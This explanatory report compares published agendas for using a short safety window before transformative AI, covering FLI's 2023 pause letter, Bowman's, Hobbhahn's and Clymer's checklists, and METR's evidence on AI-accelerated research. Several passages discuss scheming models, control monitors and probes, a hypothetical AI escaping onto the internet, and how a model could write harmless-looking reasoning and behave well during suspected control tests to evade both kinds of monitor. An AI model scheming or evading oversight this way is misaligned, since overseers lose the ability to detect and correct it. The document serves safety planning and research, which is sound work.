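# What to do with a few months before transformative AI: the published safety agendas compared

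## What a short safety window is and how one could arise

A safety window is a period of weeks or months in which AI developers slow or stop the work that makes their systems more capable, and use the time for safety work before AI reaches a dangerous threshold. Researchers, AI companies and policy groups have published lists of what to do in one. Many of these lists are for a window shortly before transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

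The worry behind the lists is a feedback loop. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. A better model speeds up that work, so its successor arrives sooner and takes on more of it. The rapid rise in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Companies and newspapers often use the term "recursive self-improvement", which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines more strictly as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Rodriguez explains the safety problem in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where he writes that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next one.

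### Where the threshold lies

Authors disagree about which event marks the start of transformative AI, and the disagreement could move the window by months or years.

The lowest threshold in use is a threefold speed-up of research labour at an AI company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up would leave the company indifferent between keeping its AI tools and trading them for technical staff who did four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking. Tripling labour in this sense does not triple the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas.

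Other authors use a later threshold, full automation, when AI research no longer needs people at any stage. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, which would be a step toward full automation.

Authors who care most about what happens afterwards set their threshold by whether AI could take over safety work. They plan around the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. One such threshold, Min-Handoff, is defined only by ability, so a model can reach it and still be unfit for the job because nobody has established that its aims are sound.

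### Why the window comes late

A developer with only a few months for safety work wants to use them when they will improve safety most, and there are two reasons to wait until just before the threshold. The first is that the models worth studying exist by then. Scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its developers while pursuing them, is hard to investigate in models too weak to do it well, and a technique that works on last year's model may fail on the one at the threshold. The second is that the models can do part of the safety research. If AI triples the staff's output, three months yield about nine months' worth of human labour, and a tenfold increase yields about thirty. Work limited by compute or human checking speeds up much less.

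In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd adds a political argument for a small delay. An extra year at the point where the feedback loop becomes possible could cut the risks significantly, and it is easier to ask for than an indefinite pause. He estimates that an unrestrained intelligence explosion would take 3 to 12 months, and he would rather spread it over ten years. Joe Carlsmith thinks that even if AI systems do nearly all the research into alignment (making a model's aims the ones its developers intend), the outcome still depends on how long they have. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but writes on his own account.

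A developer that waits until the threshold to stop will spend the final period working with models that may already be scheming, and if its safeguards fail before then, it will have no window left to use. People must also check the research that AIs produce, and once that checking becomes the bottleneck, developing a more capable assistant before stopping adds little. A developer with a large lead could avoid part of the dilemma by pausing early and again at the threshold, but few plans assume that anyone will have such a lead.

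### Four ways a window can arise

**A leader spends its lead time.** Lead time is how long a developer could stand still before a competitor caught up. Carlsmith calls using it for safety "burning a lead". One cautious company can do this without anybody's agreement, but the window can be no longer than the lead. Planners who assume a responsible company is ahead usually give it a lead of one to twelve months. The company cannot sensibly spend all of that, since the AI systems that take over after a handoff also need some margin. In a small example from autumn 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Pre-training is the long first stage of training. A company may also stop and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith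 treats this as a separate choice, "dropping out of the race", which frees more resources for safety but leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before.

**Rivals agree to halt.** Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" of this kind in June 2026, with the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reported. The company would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a halt by one company would only change who leads. Tom's Hardware said a coordinated halt was obviously not going to happen.

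Carlsmith is less sure that such agreements are hopeless, and he gives a numerical example. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) runs a 50% risk of human extinction, against 60% if its rival builds it first. If the rival is rushing, the country does better to rush too, because the risk is lower and the winner shapes the world if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. A country that then rushes alone adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in return for a better position among the survivors, and it may well choose not to. Each side therefore wants to hold back if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Even in a stag hunt, expecting the other side to defect can cause the defection. The example also requires both sides to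 believe in the danger, and Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't will race regardless.

**A law imposes a waiting period.** A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable models. The closest example is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists "speed limits" on self-improvement among five principles for American legislation. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. Such a rule would create a short window after every new model. Developers could still use older models for capability work during that window, so the rule would slow the self-improvement loop without stopping it. Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Carlsmith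 thinks domestic regulation is the most promising kind of collective restraint, and asks why a company that might endanger everyone should face lighter demands than an airline or a nuclear plant. However, a national law cannot bind foreign competitors.

**A government orders a stop.** No government is known to have ordered a frontier developer to halt training, so this example is hypothetical. Todd imagines an AI system that escapes onto the internet and shocks a government into acting. He wants officials and companies to agree beforehand on "red lines", dangerous behaviours that trigger a prepared response, from a report to the authorities up to a broad slowdown. A stop of this kind could begin within days, and developers would enter it with whatever preparation they had already done.

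### How far AI research is automated in late 2026

For most of the year, the public evidence consisted of figures that AI companies published about themselves. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result. In September, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the June numbers, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

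None of this established that the models themselves were improving twice as fast. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. By September, in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

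The evidence changed on 5 November, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, reported its findings after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

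The estimated doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from released models either, because these alone, as thezvi grants, are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go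 faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's independent judgement of data about one company that only Anthropic holds.

Anthropic's position has since changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible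 that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her model, capability is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, all the extra growth must come from the algorithms. If each had contributed one unit of growth, the algorithms would now have to contribute three. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to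 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so she puts today's speed-up of labour at perhaps 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times, but such polls are weak confirmation, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

If she is roughly right, Anthropic has already passed the threefold mark, and under the least demanding definition it is too late for a window just before transformative AI. The stricter definitions still leave time for one. Amodei said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could soon be able to. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

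### What the lists contain

Many items on the lists concern the models themselves. An alignment audit is a structured search for harmful or hidden aims in a particular model. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal computations rather than only its outputs. They become more valuable as models develop evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Security measures are meant to stop thieves from copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The research institute RAND grades this protection from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

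Other items involve moving compute, staff and AI labour from capability work to safety, or telling governments what a company has built. Several are meant to prepare for the decision to proceed or stop. For example, a developer might write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might also admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Some authors add emergency powers, safeguards against the concentration of power, the welfare of AI systems and public consent.

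The items differ most in how they fit into a few months. A developer could finish some of them in that time, such as a written briefing for a government. It could only start others, probably including research on how to align systems far more capable than people. The rest must exist before the window opens. Todd's proposed off-switch is one of these. Engineers could design chips that let someone track and shut down the compute an escaped AI is using, but the chips must have this feature before the AI escapes.

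## The six-month pause letter of 2023 and its policy list

The first widely read agenda for what to do with a few months appeared when AI systems could do very little AI research. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In April FLI published a paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). No pause followed, but governments later attempted many of the paper's recommendations, so it is possible to measure how long each one took.

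### What FLI asked of the laboratories

During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, which would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, with more of it devoted to making existing systems accurate, interpretable and robust. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose it. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

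FLI was less clear about when the pause would end. Its letter set a minimum of six months, but in its policy paper FLI asked laboratories to hold off until they had protocols that met the reasonable-doubt standard. No developer could have met that standard in 2023, so a pause on the paper's terms might have lasted years.

The laboratories did not pause. At the end of May, FLI wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there was no sign of even a slowdown and that competition had intensified. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk had never expected anyone to agree. The companies did write safety rules while they trained new models. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, six months after the letter, and 16 companies signed common commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those commitments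 are voluntary and fall far short of the reasonable-doubt standard, but they suggest that companies can draft a first protocol in months without stopping their other work.

### The seven recommendations to governments

FLI's first recommendation was that accredited outside auditors should certify general-purpose models before release. The United States had only a voluntary risk framework, under which, FLI complained, a company could "accept" the risks it created for everyone else. The EU's draft AI Act already contained assessments for high-risk uses, some by third parties, but the EU has since postponed them, and the first will not apply until December 2027. Narrow audits came quickly, with New York City enforcing independent bias audits of hiring software from July 2023 under a 2021 law. Audits of general-purpose models have taken longer. California's governor vetoed a bill in September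 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, and the state's 2025 law instead makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Since August 2025, a voluntary EU code of practice has committed its signatories to bring in outside evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) are also voluntary.

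FLI's second recommendation was that governments grant access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment. Compute is easier to measure than talent or data, and a few suppliers control the hardware. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, and chips would carry firmware that could alert a regulator to an unauthorised training run. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not require permission for them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

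The technical part of this recommendation is still unfinished. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus in late 2026 that the tools for verifying what chips are doing were still in development and would probably take some time to become reliable. He and other researchers proposed a ten-year pause based on chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. He thinks large violations would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. But the plan depends on engineering that nobody has completed, more than three years after FLI asked for something similar.

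FLI adopted the economist Anton Korinek's blueprint for national AI agencies. An agency would decide which systems needed oversight, demand impact assessments, enforce its findings and publish the general lessons. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, seven months after the letter, but the institute can test models only with the developers' consent. The EU's AI Office opened in early 2024, but under the AI Act's timetable its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. A government can evidently hire testers within months, but the EU took more than three years from the letter to give its office that legal authority.

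Liability law has changed even more slowly. FLI proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless, and wanted companies that deploy a model to share that liability. A revised EU directive, adopted in October 2024, extends no-fault product liability to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The directive is weaker than FLI's proposal because claimants must still show that the product was defective.

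The recommendation on leaks was a response to the leak of Meta's restricted LLaMA model, which somebody put on the internet in early March 2023. Weeks later, Meta could not say who had done it. FLI wanted governments to require watermarks inside models so that an owner could identify a stolen copy. The watermark could be a pattern in the weights or a trained response to particular inputs. No government is known to have required this, though Biden's order did make developers report how they protected their weights. A watermark is a modest defence because it helps the owner sue after a theft but would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

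Public money for safety research was the first item on the policy list to arrive. FLI cited an estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe, which it said was probably too low, and contrasted this with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. It asked for more funding for alignment, robustness and interpretability, and for a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory. In April 2023, a month after the letter, the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers had planned the taskforce before the letter appeared, and initially it was also meant to build up national capability.

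The last recommendation covered AI-generated content, which some governments had already begun to regulate. FLI noted that California required some chatbots to disclose that they were not human. China had required labels on synthetic media since January 2023, and in September 2025 it began requiring machine-readable marks inside the files as well. FLI also wanted AI systems that give financial or legal advice to meet the same duty of loyalty as a human adviser.

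### Months from the letter to the first measures

The table gives times in months from 22 March 2023, rounded to the nearest month. "First step" means the earliest clear case of a measure that does part of what FLI asked for. The last column shows what has come closest to meeting the full request.

| Item | First step | Closest to the full request |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety protocols | Anthropic's own policy: 6 months | Voluntary commitments by 16 companies: 14 months |
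| Outside audits | New York City, hiring software only: 3 months | EU code of practice, voluntary: 28 months |
| Control of compute | US reporting order, since revoked: 7 months | Access conditional on a risk assessment: none known |
| National agencies | UK AI Safety Institute, no legal powers: 7 months | EU AI Office with enforcement powers: 40 months |
| Liability | EU directive adopted: 19 months | Deadline for member states to apply it: 45 months |
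| Protection against leaks | US reporting order, since revoked: 7 months | Compulsory model watermarks: none known |
| Safety research funding | UK taskforce: 1 month | A quarter of national laboratories' resources: none known |
| Labels on AI content | China: in force before the letter | China, marks inside files: 29 months |

Most of the steps that governments took within seven months of the letter needed no new legislation. British ministers had a budget and could recruit staff. Biden relied on a 1950 statute that lets presidents demand information from industry. The New York audits do rest on a new law, but the city had passed it 15 months before the letter. Measures that required new laws took between a year and a half and four years. Even those figures understate how long legislation takes, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before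 its rules for general-purpose models took effect.

Urgency did shorten some steps. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had them in force by August. They require a security assessment before many public releases, though the assessment deals largely with content. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that had barely mentioned them. It could do this quickly because the bill already existed. It is hard to say how much credit FLI deserves, since ChatGPT had alarmed politicians before the letter appeared.

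When the six months ran out, FLI collected assessments from the letter's signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus said that no new laws had passed, which was fair for the United States and the European Union but overlooked China. FLI's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the steering wheel and brakes for AI did not yet exist.

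An executive order is quick because it needs no vote in the legislature, but the next president can cancel it just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's after 15 months. Judging by this record, a government with a few months could probably set up a testing team, release money and demand information under existing powers. It could pass a law in that time only if somebody had already drafted it and debated most of its contents.

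### Whether there was anything useful to do in 2023

Amodei did not sign the letter. In September 2026, when he called for a slowdown himself, he explained that the earlier proposal had made little sense to him because the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He had taken a similar position in November 2024, when he told a conference that models were still not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, as Fortune (2024) reported.

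Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, had made a similar case from the history of the field. She argued that alignment researchers who worked mainly from theory had produced little of use for modern systems, and that some of their ideas had misled people. She expected a pause to set alignment research back again. The comparison is imperfect because the letter would have left researchers GPT-4 to study, and the earlier theorists had nothing like it. But Amodei is still right that nobody in 2023 could have audited an agent for scheming, because the available models could barely act as agents.

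FLI replied that the six months were for making a start. It conceded in its FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but hoped that the pause would direct political will towards them. In its policy paper, it argued that a pause would keep the technology from advancing while officials laid the foundations for governing it. According to The Decoder, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, considered the letter a success in September 2023 because it had brought the dangers into mainstream discussion, and he thought that agreeing on safety standards would itself bring about the pause.

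FLI's precedent was the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Biologists called for a halt to some experiments in July 1974 and agreed on provisional rules at Asilomar seven months later, in February 1975. The US government issued official guidelines in June 1976, about two years after the call. This timetable is probably optimistic for AI companies, because the biologists were a small community without billion-dollar products to defend.

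Other critics saw plenty to do in 2023 but thought FLI had picked the wrong things. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats instead of the misuse of existing systems, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Several items in the policy paper, such as audits for discrimination and labels for chatbots, would have applied to the systems they were worried about.

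Amodei's objection is strong against the technical half of the agenda but much weaker against the half for governments. Legislators did not need a dangerous model to create an agency or decide who is liable for harm, and the table shows how long such work takes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself likens slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Yet governments and companies took all the steps in the table while the laboratories kept training. The slow items needed an early start, and a six-month pause would have covered only a small part of the 40 months that the EU needed for an agency with enforcement powers. In a July 2026 statement that Clark reprinted, employees of AI companies still warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier.

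## Three checklists for an AI developer near the threshold

Several people had already published long answers when Amodei recalled his old question about what anyone would do with the extra time. They expected AI companies rather than governments to make the decisions, so most of the items on their lists are tasks for a company's own staff.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, drew up an early version in 2022. He used a method he called nearcasting, which assumes that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one, and asks what the people involved should do. He imagines a company called Magma, a name he took from Cotra. Magma believes it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a powerful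 system whose aims it has misjudged, but if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one instead.

Karnofsky gives Magma one list for the period before it has a system that is both powerful and safe. The company works on alignment, protects its models against theft, makes deals or merges with rivals to reduce the pressure to race, and produces evidence about the risks to share with everyone. Once Magma trusts a system, it can use it to find software vulnerabilities, improve alignment methods and help an international agency (also imaginary) monitor other projects.

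Two forecasters who worked through this scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 25% and 56%. They estimated that a twofold change in the effort to reduce risk would change the risk by only about 3% and 0.4%, respectively, in relative terms. Their ranges were wide, but the estimates suggest that a longer checklist may not reduce the risk much.

### Nineteen tasks before the threshold

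In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his personal view of what Anthropic or a similar company would have to get done. He defines transformative AI as AI that could replace a person in any remote job, including AI research. He divides the work into three chapters by what the best models can do. The first chapter, before transformative AI, has 19 items. The second, when the best models are roughly as capable as people, has six. The third, when they far exceed people, has none, because Bowman expects that by then governments will be heavily involved and the company will already have made its most important decisions.

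The company must first stay near the frontier, since safety researchers without access to the best models could do little of the later work. It must also learn to get useful research out of expert-level models without anything going badly wrong. Alignment can be imperfect at this stage if the company builds safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to do harm. This approach, called control, includes automated monitoring, spot checks by people, and tests in which staff build a deliberately misaligned model and see whether it can get past the safeguards. Bowman thinks progress on control is easier to measure than progress on alignment.

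Much of the rest is groundwork for safety cases. He wants the company to keep a few draft safety cases for the situations it is most likely to face, and to choose research projects that would fill gaps in them. Interpretability could supply some of the strongest evidence, but he plans for the more likely case, in which it falls short and the company needs other methods.

Several of these items have to exist well before anyone needs them. Anthropic sorts its models into AI safety levels, which determine the safeguards each model requires. Bowman wants strong tests for level 5 by the time a model reaches level 4, because a good test takes many attempts to build. He also wants outside organisations trusted widely enough to judge safety cases, and calls their absence the most urgent safety problem Anthropic cannot fix by itself. A company also needs financial and technical plans for pausing,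 because without them a pause could ruin it.

The six items in the second chapter are the ones meant for something like a safety window. The company defends its model weights against the most capable states, probably with air gaps that make research much harder. It tests models constantly and mostly automatically, since each new training trick may change what a model can do. It deploys some dangerous systems under strict safeguards, addresses AI welfare, and builds tools that help institutions make difficult decisions. The largest task is to find a way to align AI far more capable than people. Bowman says the company must solve this perfectly before the chapter ends, or perfect a substitute such as corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He expects AI researchers to do much of this work while the staff still understand it well enough to judge it.

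Bowman gives no durations. He warns that many of the first 19 tasks will still be unfinished when the second chapter begins, and that that chapter may end abruptly if an intelligence explosion starts. The commentator thezvi objected that much of this amounts to doing the safety work carefully, without explaining how. Another reader thought the strongest security came too late, because a model that makes AI researchers five times as productive is already worth a major state's effort to steal and could well appear in the first chapter.

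### A company that will wait three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, judges the lists by Karnofsky and Bowman inadequate given the stakes. He imagines an AI company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan, as long as doing so delays the company by no more than three months.

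The company must meet at least two conditions. First, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the weights and the company's technical secrets must be safe from nearly all attackers, because otherwise a thief could run the same model without any of the safety measures. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not scheme successfully. The company can meet this condition by detecting the scheming or by preventing the model's plans from working.

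Hobbhahn is deliberately pessimistic about everything else. He assumes that alignment research produces no breakthroughs in the next two or three years, so the company has to rely on somewhat better versions of its existing tools. He also assumes that there is no major treaty or American law to help, and that nobody is willing to stop racing. He is more optimistic about the company's leaders, who he assumes would actually use their first powerful AI for safety.

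He then sorts the work into two layers. The first is what he considers indispensable, starting with a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If that text is readable and reflects the model's real reasons, monitors can catch a plan to deceive before the model acts on it. He would accept twice the running cost to preserve this in ordinary use and five times the cost where the stakes are high. If training produces models whose reasoning nobody can read, the company has to rely mainly on control and assume the model is scheming.

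The monitors are fairly simple. A smaller model can read a larger one's output, and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) take so little compute that a company could run thousands at once. But engineers need good examples to train the monitors on, and must set the alarm thresholds so that real cases don't get lost among false alarms. In early 2025 Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to do this. He also proposed searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming, a cheap project that only someone with a company's data could do. The company should decide in advance what evidence would make it retrain or discard a model.

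Security has the longest lead time in this layer. Hobbhahn thinks a company probably cannot meet all the recommendations for RAND's highest security level within two or three years. Some protections that the company will need when AI research becomes automated may also take a few years to develop, so it would need to start on them before they seem necessary. He would also give the company's security staff each new model about three months before its release so they can use it to strengthen the company's defences.

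The second layer contains better training methods, publication of the company's safety plans, a stronger safety culture and basic research such as interpretability. He ranks basic research lower because he thinks relying on getting the fundamentals right first is too risky when only two or three years remain. He suggests that researchers might do better to write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later. He doubts that any company could build the safety culture he wants in time, so he would accept leaders who agree on what evidence would make them pause and then look for it.

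Almost all of this comes before the three months begin. The delay itself is most useful for putting the new AI to work on alignment, control and security. How much that achieves depends on how much the AI speeds up research, which nobody knows. Hobbhahn gives a tenfold speed-up as an example of what his first important AI might provide, which would fit two and a half years of work into the three months. Elsewhere he imagines a model that does a century of human safety research in less than a year, which would fit more than 25 years of work into the same period. At the lower rate, a company could probably improve its monitors and finish some audits. A general solution to alignment would need a speed-up closer to the higher one.

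He admits that his plan is inconsistent in places. A company that refuses to pause for longer than three months might also refuse to pay twice as much for readable reasoning.

### When Magma should stop racing

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* later the same month. He borrows the name Magma for a responsible company that wants to keep its own systems from causing a catastrophe and to reduce the danger from other developers. Magma lacks the staff and compute to do everything at once, so he offers rules for what it should prioritize and when.

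Magma should increase its models' capabilities aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up AI software research. Until then, it should devote most of its safety resources to preparing for that moment instead of to the modest risks of its current models. It should mostly prepare by raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and preparing extreme security. All three are prerequisites, and Magma should get the safety research itself from its AI systems in the last months.

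The rules follow from the argument for a late window, and they are the riskiest advice on any of the lists. A company that races until it reaches the threshold leaves everyone, including itself, less time to prepare, and its managers may then find reasons to keep going.

Clymer describes three ways Magma's efforts could end. Magma may hand the safety problem over to AI systems that have made its human researchers obsolete. It may join other developers in a coordinated pause of more than about four months. Or it may "self-destruct", giving up its place at the frontier to push governments and the public towards restraint. Most of his milestones are capabilities rather than dates, and the main exception is the length of the pause.

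Handing research over to AIs requires more than an absence of scheming. A reader whose proposal resembled Bowman's pointed out that people would have to defer to the AIs on questions where nobody could check the answers. The AIs would therefore need judgement at least as good as well-regarded humans have, and would have to try hard even when nobody could tell whether they had. He wanted more than three years to pass after that point before anyone needed to build anything much more capable.

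### What each author expects from a pause

Bowman, Hobbhahn and Clymer all want the first highly capable models to do safety research, and want the company to prepare for this. Bowman has the company build control measures in his first chapter so that the models can help with safety research in the second. Hobbhahn makes a trustworthy first AI researcher one of his two minimum conditions. Clymer has Magma spend part of its scarce preparation time learning how to get good research out of its models.

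The three checklists differ on pausing. Bowman wants the company to be able to pause until it has adequate safeguards, which may never happen. Hobbhahn plans for a company that will accept a delay of three months at most. Clymer counts a longer pause as a good outcome if other developers join it. A six-month pause by Magma would be twice as long as Hobbhahn's plan allows. Bowman would judge it by whether the safeguards were ready at the end, and Clymer by whether Magma's rivals had paused too.

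Rivals could also make the safety work irrelevant. A reader told Hobbhahn that about nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a roughly comparable model, probably without stealing any weights. If that is the usual gap, a company that waits three months to finish its audit could see a competitor deploy a similar model, unaudited, before then. Better security would not prevent this, because the competitor would have built its own model.

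### Plans that need everything to go right

Critics often say that safety plans depend on too many conditions. One critic counted eight in Google's plan of April 2025 and noted that there were more. If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The critic wanted plans with alternative measures, so that if the assumption behind one is false, another still works. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

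Karnofsky offered one answer in 2023, before any of the three checklists appeared. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he distinguishes a plan from a playbook. Somebody who wants to start a company needs a plan, because doing nothing will certainly not produce a company. He thinks the world has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts grow no further, so people can work from a playbook, trying several useful things and doing more of whatever works.

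Karnofsky's playbook has four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Even a loose voluntary standard could make companies more cautious, and a government might later copy it into law. A careful company with a lead of several months could run huge amounts of automated alignment research, or produce convincing demonstrations of the danger if the research failed. Even security that only made each theft take months would help gain time. Karnofsky finds the careful company the hardest of the four to judge, and discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

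His answer only works for people who share his view of the starting odds. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain by default will gain little from a collection of small improvements and still needs a plan.

The same dispute arose over Hobbhahn's first layer, because he had written that any plan without the items in it would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first AI researcher from scheming successfully, even without control as a second line of defence. Hobbhahn conceded the point about wording and made a much weaker claim, that leaving out an item clearly exceeded the risk he thought humanity should take.

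That reply answers the criticism of his individual safeguards, but his two minimum conditions still apply. If a company had an independent 70% chance of meeting each, it would meet both only 49% of the time. Bowman has a similar problem at the end of his second chapter, where everything depends on solving alignment or corrigibility perfectly. Clymer's plan is broader because Magma needs to reach only one of his three end points.

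Backup measures help less when they fail for the same reason. A model that learns to write harmless-looking reasoning might also learn to behave well whenever it suspects a control test, and then both reasoning monitoring and control tests would fail. Hobbhahn wants experiments on this, such as whether monitors that read a model's text miss the same cases as probes that read its internal activity. A company could run these experiments within a few months if it already had both kinds of monitor.

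### What has changed since the lists appeared

Bowman wrote his checklist with Anthropic in mind, and it relied on the company's policy of stopping when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's later proposal to stop only if its rivals verifiably do the same is closer to Clymer's coordinated pause.

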